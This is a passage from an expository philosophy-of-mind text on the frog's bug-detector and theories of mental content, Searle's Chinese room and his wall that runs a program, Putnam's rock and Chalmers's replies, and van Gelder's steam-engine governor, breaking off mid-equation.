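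Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. You can mistake crumpled paper for a cat only because cats cause thoughts of cats, but cats would cause those thoughts even if paper never fooled you. A fly sets off the frog's cell only because it is small, dark and moving, so on this theory the cell stands for small dark moving things. Fodor accepted that a frog snapping at a pellet makes no mistake. Critics object that he described this dependence without explaining what in the brain would produce it.

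### What the cell is for

Most of the rival theories start from biology. Like Elber-Dorozko, they base a part's function on its history of selection, so a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. A state with this kind of function can fail to perform it, and an error could be such a failure.

Fred Dretske proposed in the 1980s that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state indicates something if, under normal background conditions, the state never occurs without that thing. A ringing doorbell stops indicating a visitor if squirrels start ringing doorbells. He tried the idea on bacteria whose tiny internal magnets align them with the earth's magnetic field and so lead them down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is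 to indicate where the oxygen-free mud is, but Dretske saw that one could equally say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

The frog's cell raises the same difficulty. It helped the frog's ancestors by indicating food, and it did that by indicating small dark moving things. Dretske answered that a state has a definite content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of cues covers all the ways. On this view, a frog's inborn detector has no definite content, so it can't be wrong about anything. This is a serious drawback, because the requirement denies definite content to all inborn perception, and Dretske later dropped it for most purposes. His strict notion of indicating is also a problem, because ancestral frogs must sometimes have snapped at things that weren't food.

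Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal, which may be another animal or another part of the same animal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving benefited their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. In the frog, the prey-catching system uses the signal, and that system benefited past frogs only when there was food in front of them. On her theory, the firing therefore means that there is frog food there, and a frog that swallows a pellet is wrong.

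Critics reply that this account makes the content too specific. Diseased flies did past frogs no good, and neither did healthy flies with a crow nearby, so by the same reasoning the firing should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows. It isn't clear that this answer rules out "uninfected" while keeping "food", because a moving speck is evidence of an uninfected fly in much the same way as it is evidence of food.

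Paul Pietroski illustrated the objection with an imaginary species, the kimu. These colour-blind animals acquire a mutation that lets them see red and enjoy it, so each morning they climb a hill to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She thinks we have to separate what a state represents from what triggers it, because otherwise a tortoise, which can't see that its food is nourishing, could never represent it as nourishing.

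Karen Neander reaches the opposite conclusion about the frog. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. Nothing in the frog's eye responds to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured frogs for responding to it. The state's content is "something small, dark and moving", so a frog that responds to a pellet is not making a mistake. Frogs can still be wrong on her theory. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, will lunge at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Its visual system is then responding to things it does not have the function of responding to.

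Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, suggests settling such disputes by asking which content fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour, and argues that Millikan's theory fails this test. Vision scientists explain how an eye picks out a target by its size, contrast and movement, and that explanation doesn't need the content "food". Schulte's test is a better way to choose than consulting intuitions about frogs, and it favours Neander's theory for perception. But her theory covers little else. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, need another account because tomorrow doesn't cause them.

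Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't settle whether the frog's inner state is about flies or about small dark moving things. If every fly in the pond is a small dark moving thing, and every small dark moving thing is a fly, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. Millikan and Neander each give a reason for choosing one description, but they choose different ones. They agree about what sets off the cell, what happens next and what fed the frog's ancestors, and disagree only about which link in that chain to call the content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's content is indefinite, much as the word "bald" is vague, which would explain why the experts still disagree. This is much easier to accept for a frog than for a person who believes there is a fly in the soup, and Bergman thinks the vagueness doesn't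 extend to human beliefs.

All these theories make content depend on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact copy of him, now called Swampman. The copy would talk as Davidson did, and his friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learnt nothing, so on these theories his brain states have no functions of the relevant kind and he has no thoughts about anything. Many people find this absurd, and some theorists avoid it by basing functions on what a part contributes to survival now. Others dismiss the objection because nothing like Swampman will ever exist. Putnam gave independent support in 1975 for the idea that content depends on more than the state of the brain. He argued that if a planet called Twin Earth had a different liquid in its lakes that looked and tasted like water, your exact double there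 would be thinking about that liquid when you were thinking about water.

### A map of where the bug is

Structural theories, such as Craik's, give a different answer. They hold that inner states represent part of the world by mirroring its relations, as a map mirrors the distances between towns. A single cell that is either on or off has hardly any structure to compare with the world. But Lettvin and his colleagues found that the fibres end in four sheets in the frog's brain, one for each kind of fibre, and that each sheet is laid out like the retina. Neighbouring places in a sheet correspond to neighbouring directions in front of the frog, so the frog has something like a map of where the small moving things are.

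In the 1940s, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry cut frogs' optic nerves and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their old places in the brain, so the map was now wrong. The frogs struck in the opposite direction from the fly and never learnt to do better. Lettvin's team later cut nerves without turning the eyes, and after about three months all four sheets had re-formed in the right order. On a structural theory, Sperry's frogs were wrong about where the fly was. A frog that correctly locates a pellet and snaps at it doesn't make this mistake, because its map shows positions but doesn't distinguish flies from pellets.

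A structure resembles many things it doesn't represent. A map of the New York subway might match the connections among some group of neurons in your brain, but it doesn't represent them. The subway also resembles its map, but doesn't represent it. Something else has to determine which of the matching things a structure stands for, and the usual candidates are what causes its states and what the animal uses them to do. If a theory adds these, structure explains how much detail a representation can carry, while causes and functions mostly determine what it is about. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) accepts this and bases content on correlation in some systems and on structure in others, provided that the system uses them to achieve something.

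### Content as a convenient description

Dennett thought this search for the true content of the frog's inner state was misguided. We often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. He called this the intentional stance. He held that if it works reliably and in detail, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing has beliefs. We can say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly if this helps us predict its behavior, but no further fact would make "fly" right and "food" wrong. A response as rigid as the frog's may be better described as a reflex.

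Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, asks what entitles us to make such predictions. Suppose you see a corner of a sheet of paper, with ink marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought the marks came from a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we assume that natural selection, or something it produced, shaped the animal to act sensibly. She concludes that the intentional stance depends on facts about design, and that these facts fix most contents within fairly narrow limits. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a history of selection can explain why frogs behave sensibly without determining whether their cells stand for flies or food.

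Frances Egan takes the computations literally. Cells in the frog's eye transform patterns of light in a way that scientists can describe mathematically, and that description would hold wherever the frog was. She regards content as a gloss that scientists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. Someone studying how frogs stay alive in a pond may say that the cell represents food, and someone studying how the eye picks out a target may say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Whether the frog misrepresented the pellet then depends on which explanation we are giving.

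In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) thinks that views of this type, when pressed, tend to collapse into one of the positions they were supposed to replace. If a gloss is true of the frog, something about the frog and its surroundings presumably makes it true, and we again need a theory of content. If nothing does, it is hard to see how Egan differs from the eliminativists, who think that talk of content should disappear from science. Egan's best defence is that a gloss can be useful without being arbitrary, like the choice of a map's scale. But anyone who accepts this defence has given up part of the claim that thinking is literally computation over representations, because the representing, unlike the computation, then depends on what the scientist wants to explain.

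### A job for a representation

The theories so far mostly assume that the frog's cell represents something. William Ramsey questioned this in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Morgan (2013) retells his challenge in *Representations gone mental*. Suppose a physiologist says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. After hearing how the kidney works, you would want to know what the word "representation" added. Ramsey thinks we should ask the same of psychologists. If their theory mentions representations, they have to show that some state does the job of one, which includes being about something and having effects that depend on what it is about. He calls this the job description challenge.

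Ramsey argues that the frog's cell doesn't represent bugs just because it responds to them reliably. Antibodies respond reliably to germs, and the sensor in an automatic tap responds reliably to hands, but we can understand both as triggers without calling them representations. Giving the cell the function of responding to bugs doesn't make it a representation either. If you plant a tree to shade your chair, you rely on the shadow following the sun, but you use the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. Ramsey does accept structural representations, which share the structure of what they represent, because an animal can use them in place of the thing itself. His example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder runs along the groove and turns the wheels, so the car follows an S-shaped road.

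Morgan replies that detectors pass the structural test too. A dashboard's oil light mirrors the state of the oil as the fuel gauge mirrors the state of the tank, only more coarsely. The internal clocks of plants also pass the test. These are chemical cycles of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the earth's rotation, and plants use them to time their activities to the day. A plant's clock has the right structure, the right causes and a use, so it qualifies as a structural representation, and Ramsey has agreed that it might. Yet few people think plants have minds. Morgan concludes that resemblance put to use may be enough for representation but not for mental representation, which needs a better theory.

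Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, shows that the reply depends on what "using a structure" means. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Such a cell has two states, on and off, and there is always some relation between them that matches a relation between ultrasound and silence. But the cricket uses only the states, not the relation between them. Someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map does use the relation between the two cities' dots. If we require this kind of use, the cricket's cell no longer qualifies. Artiga doubts that any such requirement will pick out exactly the states that defenders of structural representation want. Offline use, for instance, is a much more specific ability than having a structure that one uses.

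The earlier cases show why offline use matters. The fly's compass holds a heading in the dark, and the rat's place cells can trace a route before the rat takes it. A plant's clock also keeps running in the dark, so the difference can't just be that a state continues without a signal. But a plant can't run its clock forward to compare what would happen at different times, the way Craik's organism does with its small-scale model. The frog's cell is even further from this, since a tenth of a second of darkness erases its response to an object that has stopped in view.

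Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Ramsey in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that covariation, like that between a tree's rings and its age, is never enough to produce a state that could be true or false. They use "the hard problem of content" for the task of explaining, in terms a natural scientist would accept, how anything comes to have conditions of truth or accuracy. In their view, biological functions don't solve it. Natural selection can explain why a frog's responses aim at flies, but a frog that swallows a pellet has failed without being mistaken about anything, just as a heart does when it stops beating. They think content arises only with language and shared practices, and that most animals manage well without it.

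They are right that covariation alone is not content, and none of the functional theories equates the two. Their comparison with the heart works well for the pellet but less well for Sperry's frogs. Those frogs missed flies in a particular direction, which depended on where the fly was and how Sperry had turned the eye. We can predict each miss by working out where the map in the frog's brain places the fly. Someone could describe the same facts as a wiring fault that sends the tongue to the wrong place, and for a frog this may be enough. That description is less satisfactory for the rats whose place cells trace paths to a place where the rats are not.

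### Asking the researchers

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers to find out what they mean by "representation". They sent more than 14,000 emails, mostly to researchers in the United States, and also advertised online. A total of 736 people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them. Participants read short descriptions of experiments, such as one in which a brain area responds to pictures of faces, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the area responds to faces, processes them, carries information about them, identifies them, represents them, or is about them.

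The great majority agreed that cognition involves representations. But when they considered a specific case, the scientists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain area represented faces, though they readily agreed that it responded to them. It made no clear difference whether the response came from one neuron or a whole area, or whether the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces. Psychologists were more willing to say that the area represented faces when it responded only to faces and not to houses as well. In the last experiment, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Most philosophers would say that a representation must be capable of error, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area had misrepresented the house. Favela and Machery suggest that the concept is so imprecise that scientists should reform or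 abandon it.

In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) accepts the results but not this conclusion, which assumes that a concept helps science only by sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers model traffic as a fluid because doing so gives them useful equations and questions, and they would be baffled if asked to rate how far they agree that the cars on a road are a fluid. To find out whether "representation" is useful, one would have to test what researchers can predict or explain when they think in terms of representations, as psychologists have done for the concept of function.

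This defends the word better than it defends the computational theory, whose supporters use the word literally. The survey may still be less damaging to them than it looks, because its descriptions covered only what a brain area responded to and, in one version, what it was connected to. None included evidence that changing the area's activity had made someone mistake a house for a face. On Baker and colleagues' strictest usage, a scientist given only that information should neither agree nor disagree.

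## Searle's Chinese room and the wall that runs a program

Philosophers who ask what a frog's inner state stands for appeal to its causes, evolutionary history or structure, not to the rules by which the state changes. On Fodor's account, thinking follows rules that respond only to the form of symbols. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that following such rules could never be enough for understanding.

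Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle had no objection to using such programs to test theories about people, which he called weak AI, but he objected to strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

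### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third batch, with rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call his replies answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

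The argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. A computer running a program changes symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. A man who knows no Chinese could follow such rules by hand, and his answers to questions in Chinese could be as good as a native speaker's.
3. He would still understand no Chinese.
4. If he understands none, neither does anything else in the room.
5. So running this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
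6. The same holds for any other program, and connecting the machine to cameras and motors makes no difference.
7. So no program is enough for understanding.

Searle defends the fourth and sixth steps mainly in his answers to critics. He also suspects that programs contribute nothing to his understanding of English, but he admits he has not shown this. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that thinking needs both computation and something else.

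The program's ability makes no difference to the argument, because the second step already allows for perfect answers. Language models can now discuss stories in fluent Chinese, and a man could in principle do all their arithmetic by hand, though each word might take him many lifetimes. If the argument works, it applies to them as much as to Schank's program. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved exactly like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, but he thought we should withdraw that judgment on learning that a program produced the behaviour. The size of language models makes the third and fourth steps harder to judge by imagining the room, since nobody can picture a rulebook that large.

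### Three replies

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is an objection to the fourth step. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, but he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Searle added that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, since we can describe digestion in the same way.

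Memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man whose heart weighs 300 grams does not weigh 300 grams. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) supports the systems reply with a thought experiment in which little demons replace the neurons of a working brain one at a time and do the same jobs. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbours, and so on, until a single demon is moving marks about on paper. The pattern of cause and effect stays the same throughout, so it would be strange if the mind disappeared. The demon need not share that mind. This is a good answer if the program copies the organisation of a brain, which Schank's did not. For other programs, the systems reply shows that Searle's fourth step needs support, but not that the system understands.

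The robot reply, from Yale, is an objection to the second half of the sixth step. In it, the computer is inside a robot that sees through a camera, walks about and hammers nails. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that rules for symbols are not enough for understanding. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others drive the motors, but the man doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes.

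The man's ignorance proves less in the robot case. Nothing inside a frog knows where the signals from its eye come from, and most theories of content allow a state to stand for something without anyone inside being aware of it. If one of those theories is right, the robot's states may stand for things around it even if the man doesn't know what they stand for. That may still fall short of a Chinese speaker's understanding. But the claim that thinking is computation over representations doesn't require computation to give the representations their content, so a computationalist can accept that the room's symbols mean nothing by themselves.

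The brain-simulator reply is an objection to the first half of the sixth step. On this view, Schank may have had the wrong program, and the right one would simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who turns valves on a huge system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The right answers come out, yet neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated brain likewise copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

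Chalmers answers that some properties depend on particular materials or conditions, and others only on how parts affect one another. A storm needs air and a flying aeroplane needs height, but he thinks a mind needs only the right pattern of interactions. To support this, he imagines a silicon circuit installed beside part of a brain, with the same inputs and outputs, and a switch between the two. If the material mattered, flipping the switch might change someone's experience of red to one of blue, but they would go on speaking and acting as before and could never remark on the change. Chalmers finds this absurd, though someone who thinks experience can vary independently of everything a person says and does may not.

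Searle allows that a machine could think, since he regards people as machines, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry. But he identifies the brain powers needed for thinking only by their effect, so nobody could use his account to check whether a silicon chip has them. Miłkowski judges the debate over the room inconclusive at best.

### A wall that runs WordStar

In 1980 Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) dropped that assumption and asked what fact about a physical object could make it a computer.

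An engineer may let 4 volts count as 1 and 7 volts as 0, but nothing about the voltages requires this. Philosophers have pointed out that the same computation could run on water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats that pull gates open as they strain towards mice. Defenders of computationalism see no problem here, since people can also make carburettors out of brass or steel. Searle replied that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which pigeons can't do, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s.

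Searle concluded that, on the textbook definition of computation, everything is a computer. He also concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because so many molecules were moving in the wall that some pattern in their movements matched the program's structure. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result.

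Searle also concluded that computing depends on an observer, and he thought no definition of computation could block this conclusion. Something is a 0 only because somebody interprets it that way, so being a 0 is not a physical property like mass. Similarly, a natural object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for someone who uses it or regards it as one. So nobody could discover that the brain is a computer the way people discovered that the heart pumps blood. Searle thought the claim that the brain is a computer had no clear sense, so he didn't call it false.

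A laptop's users interpret its states. Searle thinks cognitive scientists tacitly assume a similar user inside the brain. On Marr's account, vision produces a three-dimensional description of the scene, and Searle asks who is supposed to read it. He also denies that a program can explain what a brain does. Word-processing software simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running it. He also cites Lettvin's study of the frog's eye, arguing that once we know how the frog's visual system works, a program for it adds nothing to the explanation.

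The fly's steering circuit is evidence against this last point. Researchers described its steering cells as adding arrows, and from that description predicted roughly how much worse flies would steer with some of the cells silenced. The sum drives the turn directly, so no reader inside the fly has to interpret it. Unlike the comparison between a typewriter and a word processor, this abstract description captures the property of the cells that determines where the fly goes.

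### Putnam's rock

Searle asserted that the wall contains the pattern without showing how to find it. Putnam had given a method two years earlier, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), a book in which he attacked his own earlier theory that mental states are functional states. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through Putnam's proof in detail.

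Putnam's argument concerns a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, since radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. So the rock's states in the first minute, s1, differ from its states in the second, s2, and so on. Putnam groups the rock's states in the odd minutes as one state, a, and those in the even minutes as another, b.

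| Minute beginning | Rock's states | Group | Machine's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | a | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | b | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | a | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | b | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | a | A |
| 12:05 | s6 | b | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | a | A |

Whenever the machine should be in A, the rock is in a, and whenever the machine should be in B, the rock is in b. Under a simple definition, where running a program means passing through matching states, the rock has run the machine's program. This grouping of the rock's states looks contrived, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would exclude it. The same method works for any machine without inputs. If running the right program of this kind were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

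Because rocks don't answer questions, Putnam argued for a weaker claim about machines with inputs, which is that any machine that gives the right outputs runs every program that would give those outputs. Suppose one program answers 0 to every number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. By Putnam's reasoning, a device that runs the first program also runs the second. What happens inside a system would then make no difference to what it computes, and functionalism would amount to behaviourism.

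### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened, while a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have warmed up and gone into a state that belongs to neither group, whereas the machine must go from B to A whatever the conditions outside. Most machines also have states that they don't enter in a particular run, and Putnam's mapping doesn't match those to anything in the rock.

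Chalmers then repaired the proof. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays as it is set, such as a scratch on the surface. Suppose the machine also has states C and D, which alternate with each other but did not occur in the actual run. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B, and when it is at 2, they stand for C, D, C, D. Now if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D. So a rock with a clock and a dial does run every machine without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such machines, which only follow a fixed sequence of states, are too simple to describe a mind.

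If the two-state machine has a button and changes state exactly when someone presses it, the rock no longer implements it, because the rock's clock moves it from a to b whether or not anyone presses the button. But adding inputs is not enough to block Putnam's trick of grouping states. If a system records every input it receives, each history leaves it in a different physical state, and the trick works again, provided that the outputs are right. Two people who behaved alike would then run all the same programs, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

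So Chalmers also requires inner parts. The state of the whole system has to consist of the states of separate parts in separate places, like the squares of Turing's tape, and every combination of those states has to lead reliably to the right next one. Three on-off parts have eight combinations. If each led to a random next combination, the odds of all eight being right would be one in 8⁸, or about one in 17 million. For a thousand parts with ten possible states each, Chalmers puts the odds below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. These odds are too low for the wall, since Searle could try many ways of matching its states to the program's. But they do show that running the program takes much more than a matching series of movements in the wall.

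Chalmers admits that his definition still counts some systems as running a program when they shouldn't qualify. For example, each part of a three-part system could keep a record of the whole system's history, but the records would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps the system would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Such a system could not exist, but it shouldn't count even if it did. He suggests that the definition may need a further condition, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism produces each kind of change.

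Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened under other conditions. He defends the weaker result that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same series of states as a given program does in a particular run. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. If you cut a connection that was going to stay idle anyway, the system no longer runs the same program, yet it is hard to believe that anyone's experience would change. This is a serious problem for the view that consciousness consists in running a program, but not for Chalmers's account of what running one is. That account can accept that the cut changes the program, just as a broken 7 key changes what a calculator can compute even though it can still add 2 and 2.

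The brain passes Chalmers's test because it has billions of separate parts that reliably affect one another. If some of its quantities vary continuously, he thinks a step-by-step description can come close enough, since noise in the brain blurs the finest differences. The stomach also passes the test for some program. Chalmers accepts this, but he holds that running the brain's program is enough for thinking, whereas running the stomach's program is not enough for digestion. It is then hardly in doubt that the brain computes, and the case for a computational mind depends mainly on his argument that minds depend only on organisation. His account does not require representations, and he suspects that the stronger theory, on which thinking operates directly on meaningful symbols, is false.

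Part of Searle's point about observers still holds. Suppose a circuit gives out a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high counts as 1, the circuit performs "and". If high counts as 0, it performs "or", because its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing in the circuit favours either reading, though its voltages do not depend on an observer. Chalmers accepts that one system runs many programs at once and that we choose which to talk about. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that this is a problem for anyone who thinks running the right program is enough for a mind, since one physical system might then have several minds. Chalmers is willing to accept that a powerful computer running two suitable programs would have two minds.

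### What the mechanism is for

Searle grants that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone regards them as pumps. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, treats computing the same way. He defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and perhaps from its internal states, by a general rule that applies to all relevant strings. A string is a series of distinct items, such as the digits of a number.

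The rock does not qualify as a computer because processing strings is not its function. Searle's wall has the function of holding up the building, and the movements of its molecules play no part in running WordStar. The stomach is a harder case because it is a mechanism with a function and turns inputs into outputs. Piccinini's 2015 definition, which *Review of Physical Computation* quotes, excludes it by requiring the mechanism to work on a "medium-independent vehicle". Roughly, this means the rule must not depend on what the states are made of. Digestion depends on the chemistry of food, while an adding machine could follow the same rule with cogs or voltages.

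Whether the brain qualifies depends on the version of the definition. Miłkowski reports that Piccinini and Sonya Bahar, writing in 2013, considered the brain's computations neither wholly digital nor wholly analogue. A neuron either fires or stays silent, which looks digital, but the timing of its spikes varies continuously. The 2007 definition, based on strings, therefore fits a laptop better than a brain. The later definition still excludes stomachs and rocks, but it includes the brain if the brain's signals follow rules that could work in other materials. The fly's steering circuit suggests that some do, since a simulation with quite different wiring steered by the same rules.

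Piccinini's account relies on functions, so it has the same problems that functions caused for theories of content. If a part's function depends on its history, then Swampman, the chance copy of Davidson, computes nothing, although his brain does everything that Davidson's did. As Maley (2023) explains, computation on Piccinini's account often involves representations but never needs them. A logic gate computes but doesn't seem to stand for anything. Fodor, by contrast, held that there is no computation without representation. That would exclude the rock if its states stand for nothing. But Searle says a computer's states also stand for nothing until somebody interprets them, so Fodor's requirement can't answer him without a theory of content. Piccinini can answer Searle without one, but on his account, proving that brains compute would not show that they represent anything.

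### Two meanings of "computer"

In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind proposed ending the debate over whether the brain is a computer, because the two sides mean different things by the word. In computer science, they say, a computer is any physical machinery that could compute every function a step-by-step procedure can compute, given unlimited time and memory. A thrown ball is not a computer, since it can trace out only its own path. A brain is literally a computer in this sense, because a person with pencil and paper can follow any program, and because networks of neurons can presumably do whatever artificial networks can. Outside computer science, people mean a man-made device that works through its inputs one step at a time, which a brain is not.

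This diagnosis is fair for some disputes. Anyone who objects that the brain does many things at once, or, like Brette, that it can't be programmed the way a computer can, may be rejecting a claim that computer scientists don't make. But the diagnosis doesn't apply to Searle, who started from Turing's definition rather than from ordinary computers. It also doesn't affect the Chinese room, because the man in the room counts as a computer on Richards and Lillicrap's first definition, and the question was whether following the program makes him understand Chinese.

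Their definition also needs an account of when a physical thing runs a program. If Putnam were right, a rock would run every program for a machine without inputs, and we would need a condition like Chalmers's or Piccinini's to explain why this doesn't count. The dispute over implementation therefore comes before the choice between the two meanings.

The ability to run any program is also the wrong test for a theory of thinking. Doing long division by rule doesn't show that a person sees or remembers by rule, and Chalmers calls the ability to run any program "fairly incidental" to whether the brain computes. A fly can't follow a program it is given, yet its steering circuit is among the clearest cases of computation in any brain.

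## The steam-engine governor: control without computation

Searle and Putnam argued that on a loose definition of computing, even a wall computes. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder raised a different objection to computationalism. He argued that a machine can do a clever job without computing, and that minds may work the same way. His example was the governor that James Watt used in the late eighteenth century to keep steam engines at a constant speed.

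### Two ways to steady an engine

An engine that drives the looms in a mill speeds up when someone stops a loom and slows down when the fire burns low. Opening or closing a valve in the steam pipe corrects this. Van Gelder imagined an engineer who automates the job as one would write a computer program:

1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it has to change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
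4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

A device that did this would be a relative of Turing's clerk, with inner symbols that stood for speed and pressure.

Watt's governor is much simpler. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens.

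The angle θ between the arms and the spindle changes according to this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left-hand side is the angle's acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where ω is the engine's speed and n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is gravity pulling the arms down, where g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, which grows as the arms rise or fall faster. Without friction the arms would keep swinging past their resting angle.

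Suppose the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns 60 times a minute. The first two terms balance at an angle of about 60 degrees, where each equals 17.0 radians per second squared. If a loom stops and the spindle reaches 66 turns a minute, the first term rises to 20.6 while the gravity term stays at 17.0, so the arms accelerate upwards. At a steady 66 turns a minute they would settle at about 66 degrees, and at 54 turns at about 52 degrees.

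Van Gelder treats the engine's speed as fixed in this equation, as if someone had disconnected the valve. With the valve connected, the speed depends on the flow of steam, which the arms control. The arm angle and the engine speed each continuously affect how fast the other changes, a relationship mathematicians call coupling.

### Van Gelder's argument

Van Gelder thinks the imagined governor has four features that normally come together: it has representations, it computes, it works through a cycle of steps, and its parts each do one subtask and pass on the result. He argues that Watt's governor has none of them. Its arms rise while the valve closes and the engine slows, so any division of the process into steps would be arbitrary. Without steps, it has no operations that could count as computing. The governor has physical parts, but none of them compares speeds or calculates an adjustment.

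Representation is the hardest feature to deny, since the angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed. Van Gelder replies that correlation is not enough for representation, and that this correlation holds only when the engine has settled, because the arms take time to catch up with a sudden change in speed. He also thinks that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe two quantities that constantly determine each other.

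The last two points are weak. A thermometer also takes time to catch up, and it still shows the temperature. A speedometer still shows the car's speed when the driver changes that speed in response to it. Van Gelder makes a stronger case when he uses the governor against a common argument for computationalism, that nobody can think of anything else thinking could be. Newell and Simon had relied on the lack of rival theories in 1976. Someone who had seen only the imagined governor might have concluded that regulating an engine requires calculation, but Watt's governor shows that it doesn't.

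### Hunger and wagging fingers

For a psychological example, van Gelder turned to the motivational oscillatory theory of the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, which models eating. It has equations for how motivated a person is, how much they are consuming, how strongly they prefer to approach the food, and how far away it is. The equation for motivation is:

dm/dt = M − m − c

Here m is the person's present hunger, M is the level it returns to without food, and c is the rate of eating. If M is 10 and a person whose hunger is 10 starts eating at a rate of 4, hunger at first falls at a rate of 4, then levels off towards 6. When the person stops eating, it climbs back towards 10. Combined with the other equations, this can produce a cycle of approaching food, eating, losing interest and coming back. The model has no step that lists the options and chooses the best, even though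 the person seems to be making decisions.

The best-tested model of this kind concerns a humbler ability. If you wag your two index fingers alternately and gradually speed up, at some point they switch to moving as mirror images of each other. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with one equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

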